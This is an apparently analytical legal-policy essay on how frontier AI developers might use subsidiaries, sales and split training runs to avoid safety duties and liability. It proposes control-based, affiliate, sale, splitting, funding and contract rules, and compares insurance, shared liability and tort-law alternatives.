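The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, has a rule against arranging a corporate group to avoid it, while the directive does not. The act's duties fall on gatekeepers. It defines a gatekeeper as an undertaking, a term that covers every company in a group under common control, so a platform can't avoid these duties by moving its app store into a subsidiary.

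The size thresholds would be easier to manipulate. The act presumes that a group is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its platform services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A group could divide an app store with 60 million monthly users into two stores with 30 million each, and both would be below the monthly user threshold.

Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the thresholds (quoted in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). The ban covers splits made by contract or by technical means. If the European Commission suspects such a split, it can demand the information it needs to check, and it can still name the company a gatekeeper despite the split.

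The Commission does not appear to have used this ban on splitting in any published decision. The closest dispute involved Apple, which argued that its app stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV were five separate services. SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* notes that counting them separately could have affected whether Apple met the thresholds. On 8 July 2026 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected the argument because all the stores have the same purpose, which is to connect app developers with users. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* describes the ruling as another sign of the court's deference to the Commission.

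The Commission could win that case without proving that Apple had split anything to avoid the law, because the definition of a service depended on what the stores did, not on how Apple had organised them. Proving a company's purpose is harder, as California's attorney general would have found under SB 1047. The EU clause against splitting services may still deter companies from trying, but there were only seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025, so the fact that it has not been used is weak evidence either way.

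The nearest AI equivalent to splitting a service is the split training run in restructuring E. A clause like Article 13 would cover Parent and Seller because they belong to one group, but not three unrelated companies that each modified the model for their own reasons.

### The four laws compared

Of these laws, only the Digital Markets Act treats a corporate group as a single party from the start, and it doesn't compensate accident victims.

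| Law | Event that triggers responsibility | Does it follow control? | Does it reach affiliates? | Does it require assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaties and the Price-Anderson Act | A nuclear accident | Yes for running the plant, but not for designing it | Not through ownership alone, but the American insurer has required guarantees from parents or other affiliates | Yes, insurance or other security, and in the United States a pool as well |
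| Oil Pollution Act | An oil spill or a serious threat of one | Yes for the ship's owner and operator, but usually not for the cargo's owner | Only if they own, operate or guarantee the ship | Yes, up to the liability limit |
| Product Liability Directive | Covered damage from a defective product | Partly, since developing, branding or importing a product also counts | Only if they have a role of their own, such as developer or importer | No |
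| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Splitting a service to stay below the thresholds | Yes, through control of the companies in the group | Yes | No, though gatekeepers are large groups |

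## Rules that would keep accountability with the party in control

Nuclear law requires the responsible company to show in advance that it can pay, and the Digital Markets Act counts a corporate group as one party. No AI law yet does both. In California and New York, a buyer that controls a model but didn't train it has almost no obligations. Six rules could close most of these gaps, but they all depend on a definition of control that an inspector can check.

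### Five powers over a model

In company law, control usually means the power to choose a company's directors. That test would connect Parent to Seller but not to Reseller, which Parent doesn't own. Control of a model consists of five practical powers, and each leaves evidence.

| Power | What the holder can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Run, copy or retrain the model without asking anyone | Access logs, encryption keys, hosting contracts |
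| Approving release | Decide whether and when customers get the model | Sign-off records, minutes, messages about the launch |
| Changing the model | Retrain it or alter its safeguards | Training records, and the list of people who can put a new version into service |
| Monitoring use | See what people ask the model and how it answers | Usage logs, and the list of people who can read them |
| Withdrawing the model | Switch it off for one customer or for everyone | A drill |

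For the drill, a regulator could ask Seller's staff to cut off a test customer without help from Parent's engineers. If the staff can't do it, Seller doesn't have the power to withdraw the model, even if its contract with Parent gives it that power on paper.

Most of the other evidence would be in Parent's files. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, addresses a similar problem by requiring developers to keep test results, logs of the model's behaviour and records of who could shut it down for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could hold that against the developer when deciding whether the model was defective. Legislators could extend this rule to disputes about control, so that a missing record of who approved a launch would count against Parent.

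Having one of these powers shouldn't always count as control. A security contractor may read the usage logs, and a cloud company may store the weights and be able to cut the electricity. A workable definition might be that a company controls a model if it can in practice release, change or withdraw it, or stop others from doing so, unless it only follows a customer's instructions. In restructuring A, Parent would try to use this exception by describing itself as Seller's contractor, so the exception shouldn't cover a company that trained the model or chose its safeguards. A genuine contractor that trains a model and hands over the only copy of the weights can no longer do any of these things, so it wouldn't need the exception.

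The definition should also not depend on who has legal authority on paper. If it required both authority and practical ability, Parent could escape the definition by signing the authority over to Seller while keeping its engineers.

One objection is that control is vaguer than a trademark or a number of operations, and a company wants to know before a launch whether it is responsible. The law could reduce the uncertainty by presuming that whoever holds the weights and approves releases is in control, and by letting companies ask the regulator for a ruling in advance. But a large investor that also supplies a developer's computing power may still be hard to classify, even with all the documents.

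### Divided powers and public weights

Two companies can each hold some of the powers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and suggests making the company that controls each layer liable for failures in it. Under this rule, naming a downstream company as the system's owner would not make it responsible for layers it can't control. In restructuring B, Reseller would be liable for failures in its app and its customer checks, and Parent would be liable for failures in the model.

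This works when someone can trace the harm to one company's failure. But a cyberattack might succeed both because the model's safeguards were weak and because Reseller never checked who its customer was. If each company could escape liability by blaming the other, the victims might recover nothing. When both contributed to the harm, each should be liable to the victims for the full amount, and the companies should settle their shares afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would have courts divide the cost according to each company's causal contribution and what it knew about the model's risks, among other factors.

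The model's developer is mainly responsible for some risks, even when other companies could also reduce them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that might reproduce sensitive training data. Limiting this in the model is more reliable than asking every company that builds an agent to add its own safeguard.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up some control over it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that nobody can recall or monitor weights after their release. The developer has all five powers until publication, after which it can still issue warnings and publish a safer version but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Its duties to test the model should therefore be strictest before release, and the law shouldn't order it to do the impossible afterwards. Each person who downloads the weights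 controls only their own copy. Someone who runs it at home shouldn't owe a frontier developer's duties, but a company that sells access to it might.

Developers could remain liable for a model after they give up control of it. A second model bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make a developer that releases weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from models that others derive from those weights. Open-weight developers could object that they would be paying for strangers' crimes while most of the benefits of open release go to other people. The objection is partly right. A developer that tested carefully and found no serious danger has a good case for paying less, or nothing. But exempting open-weight releases entirely would go too far, because a corporate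 group could then avoid liability by having an affiliate publish the weights.

### Six rules

| Rule | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Control | Whoever controls a model owes the safety duties for it, whatever name is on the product. |
| Affiliates | A controller's affiliates owe these duties jointly and severally with it, and must pay the fines and damages that follow from a breach. This does not apply to an affiliate that cannot direct the model's development, release or operation. |
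| Sale | A sale moves the duties to the buyer only if the seller keeps no power over the model and the regulator confirms that the buyer can perform the duties and pay for foreseeable harm. |
| Splitting | Every threshold applies to the combined activity of affiliates, and of companies that follow a common plan. |
| Funding | A controller with less than the required assets may not release a model until it shows insurance or a guarantee for the difference. |
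| Contracts | Companies may agree how to share costs among themselves. No agreement reduces what they owe to victims or regulators. |

These rules determine who is responsible, not whether victims must prove carelessness. A legislature could combine them with either negligence or strict liability.

### Downstream companies that create new risks

The control rule would be unfair if it made a developer liable for dangers someone else added. Under the product liability bill, a developer can avoid liability by proving that another company substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The change must have affected the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as substantial alteration, and neither does any change the developer should have known its release would enable.

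That division of responsibility seems sensible, and putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because it knows the original model best. The institute's strict liability bill is more lenient toward downstream companies. It exempts those that deploy, distribute or integrate a model, which could include a firm that knowingly turns a fairly safe model into a tool for cyberattacks. Other laws would still apply to that firm.

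A company can also make a model more dangerous without changing it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* examines harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and can help it carry out attacks. Building a harness takes no training compute, so its builder can never become a provider under the European Commission's one-third test. The builder doesn't control the model either. The objection that downstream companies create their own risks is therefore right in this case, and the control rule should also apply to systems. Whoever assembles a system with a new dangerous ability should have to assess it, while the model's developer keeps its duties for the model.

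### Affiliates and limited liability

The affiliate rule is the most direct answer to restructuring A. It weakens limited liability, but only for the safety duties and harm caused by breaching them. Seller's landlord and suppliers could still collect only from Seller. If that worries them, they can ask Parent for a guarantee, which the victims of an AI accident never had the chance to do.

The product liability bill is narrower. It counts an affiliate as a developer if it has "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing AI models. It exempts passive investors, lenders, licensors and individual board members who have no such authority. But Parent might fall outside this definition if it moved its engineers to Seller, approved only the yearly budget and the launch date, and left everything else to Seller's managers. Under the draft rule, the test is whether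 an affiliate *can* direct the work. A sole owner can, since it can replace the directors at any time.

A pension fund with 1% of Parent's shares has no power over the model, and neither does an investor with 10% of a start-up and one seat on its board. An investor whose contract lets it block a model's release does have that power, and the control rule could cover it directly. Some other companies could fairly object to a rule without an exemption. If Parent also owned a supermarket chain, for example, the chain's lenders would have to worry about AI accidents. Victims would lose little if the chain were exempt, because they could still claim Parent's shares in it.

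The rule could also discourage some useful investment. A company thinking of buying 60% of an AI start-up might buy only 49% to avoid the liability, or not invest at all. Any test of control gives investors a reason to stay just below the threshold, so regulators would have to check voting agreements and side contracts as well as shares.

### Buyers who take over a model

Under the sale rule, a developer could still leave the business, but it couldn't hand its duties to just any willing buyer. Before approving a sale, the regulator might ask the buyer to repeat some of the seller's safety tests, show how it would protect the weights, and pass the withdrawal drill. Reseller would probably fail, and with €5 million in assets it couldn't pay either. Parent would keep the duties until it found a better buyer.

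Requiring approval for a sale could do harm when a bankrupt developer has to sell quickly. If no buyer qualifies, someone must guard the weights or delete them, and the developer's creditors lose money. Investors in a start-up would also get less for it if few companies were allowed to buy it. These losses matter, but selling a dangerous model to a buyer that can't secure it could do the public much more harm. Models below the safety thresholds would not need approval.

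### Splitting work to stay below a threshold

The splitting rule applies regardless of why companies divided the work, which would be hard to prove. Applying it only requires adding up the two companies' training compute from their records.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, shows how easily the wording can go wrong. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. But it doesn't combine the affiliates' compute. A frontier developer must still be a single entity that trained, or initiated the training of, a model above 10^26 operations, so Parent and Seller could try to split the training as they could in California. The bill also defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that covers a company that owns Seller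 through another company, but not one that owns Seller directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but Parent's lawyers could use it.

The reference to a common plan covers independent companies that Parent pays to modify a model in stages. It doesn't cover three companies that each improve the model for their own reasons, and perhaps it shouldn't, for the sake of start-ups that make small changes to large models. To deal with that case, regulators would need to test what the finished model can do.

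### Seller with a guarantee from Parent

The funding rule would stop Seller from releasing the model until someone solvent had promised to pay for an accident. Parent is the obvious guarantor. The next table applies the earlier formula to a €2 billion accident, with amounts in millions of euros.

| Parent's guarantee | Group's total stake | Spending on care | Accident probability | Group's expected cost | Victims' expected unpaid loss |
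|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 150 | 0 | 5% | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 500 | 550 | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 26 |
| 950 | 1,000 | 16 | 1% | 26 | 10 |
| 1,950 | 2,000 | 23 | 0.5% | 33 | 0 |

In this example, a guarantee makes accidents less likely only if it exceeds €150 million, bringing the total the group stands to lose above €200 million. A guarantee of €100 million, twice what Seller owns, therefore leads to no extra care. A guarantee of €500 million makes accidents almost two-thirds less likely. A guarantee of the full €1.95 billion removes the advantage of using Seller, because the group's expected cost is then the same as if Parent had sold the model itself.

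The terms of the guarantee matter as much as the amount. Victims should be able to claim on it directly, without first suing Seller for years. If Parent sells its shares in Seller, the guarantee should continue at least until a new guarantor replaces Parent. It should also cover harm that appears after Seller has closed.

Start-ups have the strongest objection to this rule. One with €300 million in assets and no rich parent company probably couldn't buy the remaining €1.7 billion of cover at any price. The required sum should therefore depend on what the model could do, not only on how much compute went into it. A start-up whose tests show that its model gives attackers little new help shouldn't have to insure against a €2 billion attack. Even for a dangerous model, Shavell's work suggests setting the requirement below the full harm. A company that could cause a disaster and can't find anyone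 to share the risk would still have to delay release, and some useful products would arrive late or never.

The same rule might one day apply to companies without human managers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. Someone investigating an accident could then trace an AI's action to an owner. They expect such a company to take precautions because paying damages would use up resources that its AI managers need. But as with Seller, that incentive is weak if the company has little to lose.

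### What contracts may still do

According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to customers who can do little to test the model. The institute's bills would void any promise to reimburse a frontier developer. The milder draft contract rule would let Reseller promise to reimburse Parent for harm that Reseller caused, which would give Reseller a reason to check its customers.

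The institute is right about promises that make Reseller reimburse Parent for Parent's own carelessness, because a single accident could ruin Reseller for something it couldn't have prevented. Legislators could void only those promises. The wording in the product liability bill is too broad. If Parent and Seller both count as developers, it would also void Parent's promise to reimburse Seller, although a guarantee Parent gave directly to victims would probably survive.

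Developers may also take on liability by contract. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's share prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. Anthropic presumably gave these indemnities to others, since a prospectus warns investors about what a company might have to pay.

### The rules applied to restructurings A to E

| Restructuring | Who would owe the duties | What would remain unsettled |
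|---|---|---|
| A. Seller is the named provider | Parent as controller, and Seller jointly with it | Harm too large for Parent to pay |
| B. Reseller uses its own brand | Parent for the model, Reseller for its app | How they share the cost when both were careless |
| C. Parent sells the weights and licenses them back | Parent, because it still runs and changes the model | Whether Parent can later find a buyer that qualifies |
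| D. Parent excludes the EU | Parent if it runs the model, Reseller if it runs its own copy | How far Parent must go to enforce the exclusion |
| E. Parent and Seller split the training | Both | Little |
| E. Unrelated companies split the modifications | The original developer for its model, and perhaps nobody for the combined changes | How to detect a dangerous result |

D depends on who has the weights. If Parent's servers answer requests from the EU, Parent can block them, so a licence that forbids European use shouldn't be enough to free Parent from its obligations. If Reseller runs its own copy, Parent may be unable to stop it. Reseller would then control that copy, but the funding rule would keep the copy off the European market until Reseller could pay for an accident.

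### Regulating large developers as entities

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their $1 billion spending threshold would also cover a developer that only plans to spend that much in the current year. They argue partly that compute has become a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little compute to be covered by SB 1047. Some risks also aren't tied to any particular model. For example, a developer might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security.

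This would make restructuring E much less useful, because moving operations from one training run to another doesn't reduce a company's total spending. A company could still split its spending among subsidiaries. Veil piercing, one of the doctrines that Ball and Ramakrishnan would use against this, has failed in most attempts to reach a parent company, so a statute that explicitly counts affiliates' spending together would be safer.

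A spending test is weakest when a model changes hands. If Reseller bought the weights outright, it would still spend far less than $1 billion on research, so the law wouldn't cover the company that now ran the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer. Their proposal is better at deciding which groups deserve close supervision than at following a particular model, so a legislature could use a spending threshold for the first purpose and the control and sale rules for the second.

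### Compulsory insurance

The funding rule accepts a parent company's guarantee in place of insurance. Trout would not accept that for frontier developers, because an outside insurer might oversee the developer in ways a guarantor can't. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the insurer's own money is at risk for as long as the policy runs, which gives it a reason to keep watching the developer. The insurer can also refuse further cover until the developer fixes a problem.

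Trout tested whether developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, many start-ups couldn't, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout concludes that a lack of money isn't the main problem, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That doubt rests on a guess about a few people's characters. The American subsidiaries that polluted more after their parents gained protection are better evidence, and they suggest that money does matter, though Trout may be right that competition between developers matters more.

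Trout's preferred law would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only against catastrophes, with policies of about $2 billion or more. It would ban pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company. The ban also makes sense because a captive could sell a policy it couldn't pay out. If Parent's captive had €50 million and sold Seller a €2 billion policy, the policy would add only €50 million in actual cover.

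Finding insurers is the main difficulty. Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of the policy limit, and that the market would fail much above $500 million. Even if someone sold Parent a €2 billion policy at that rate, it would cost €120–200 million, compared with an expected cost of €33 million if Parent gave a guarantee and took full care.

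Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risks. According to Sellers, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, backed by a threat to make the insurance industry offer joint cover if they don't. Engineers on loan from the developers could help the mutual judge risks that ordinary insurers don't understand.

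An insurance requirement could be powerful if cover existed. Oil tankers must have liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts how the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude in 2012 by cutting off their insurance. But requiring insurance that nobody can get would amount to a ban. Until a mutual exists, accepting guarantees is more practical, although it means losing an outside inspector, the drawback Trout identifies.

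### Sharing the losses that one developer can't pay

None of the six rules helps much if Parent can pay €20 billion and its model causes €200 billion of harm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the other frontier developers should then pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on how much risk it posed, using a formula that might include compute, parameter count and AI revenue. The proposal is based on the state guaranty funds that cover claims when an American insurer fails.

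If the industry had five developers that could each pay €20 billion, victims would receive €100 billion instead of €20 billion. Parent's incentive would hardly change, because it already stood to lose everything it had. Any extra safety would have to come from its rivals, which would have a reason to watch Parent, demand audits and share safety tools. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption so that fear of competition law wouldn't deter them.

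Friedman accepts that developers might take more risks if others shared the cost. The simplest protection is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money. Friedman also considers exceptions, such as one for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, whose failure might do more harm than good. Since every developer would claim to be that company, another option Friedman mentions, treating the payments as loans, seems less open to abuse.

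Without the affiliate rule, this proposal would make restructuring A *more* attractive. Suppose Seller counts as the responsible company and runs out of money after paying €50 million. If Parent and four rivals then shared the remaining €1.95 billion equally, Parent would pay €390 million and its rivals €1.56 billion, even though Parent could have paid the full amount itself. The law would have to require the whole group to exhaust its money before rivals paid anything. Parent's rivals would at least have a strong interest in exposing any attempt to avoid that requirement.

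The scheme also depends on courts finding the first company, Parent, liable. If victims can't prove their case against it, the other developers owe nothing either.

### Leaving the matter to existing tort law

A legislature could instead pass no new rules and rely on negligence law. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, developers already owe a general duty of care to people their work foreseeably puts at risk of physical harm or property damage. This duty doesn't depend on who counts as the provider.

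Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence against the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute wants for catastrophes. One argument, which also follows from Shavell's model, is that negligence gives a company near insolvency a better reason to be careful. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and must choose a safety programme. The costs that follow from those figures are, in millions of dollars:

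| Programme | Price | Accident probability | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Total expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under a negligence rule that excuses anyone who adopts the advanced programme, it spends $50 million on that one instead, so negligence leads to the safer choice. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but these figures don't support that. The developer expects to lose only $100 million even with no safety programme, so it wouldn't spend $200 million on the comprehensive one to escape liability. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, it would choose the basic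 one and risk liability. The developer would need about $30 billion at stake before the comprehensive programme became its cheapest choice under negligence, and $37.5 billion under strict liability. In this example, the choice of liability rule matters less than how much the company can lose.

The institute replies to Ramakrishnan that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence when a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would help some victims, but it would be less useful to a hospital attacked by a criminal whose model followed instructions exactly.

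Ramakrishnan doesn't think tort law is sufficient either. The fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their models and disclosing what they find, so Ramakrishnan calls for regulation that ensures they do both. Tort law also wouldn't avoid disputes about roles. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but if the statute puts the duty on Seller, victims can't show that Parent breached it.

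California has mostly left damages to existing law. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, doesn't focus on liability for harm caused by AI systems. Legislators can also take existing claims away. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supports the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Under such a law, Parent could avoid paying for a catastrophe caused by its ordinary carelessness without setting up Seller.
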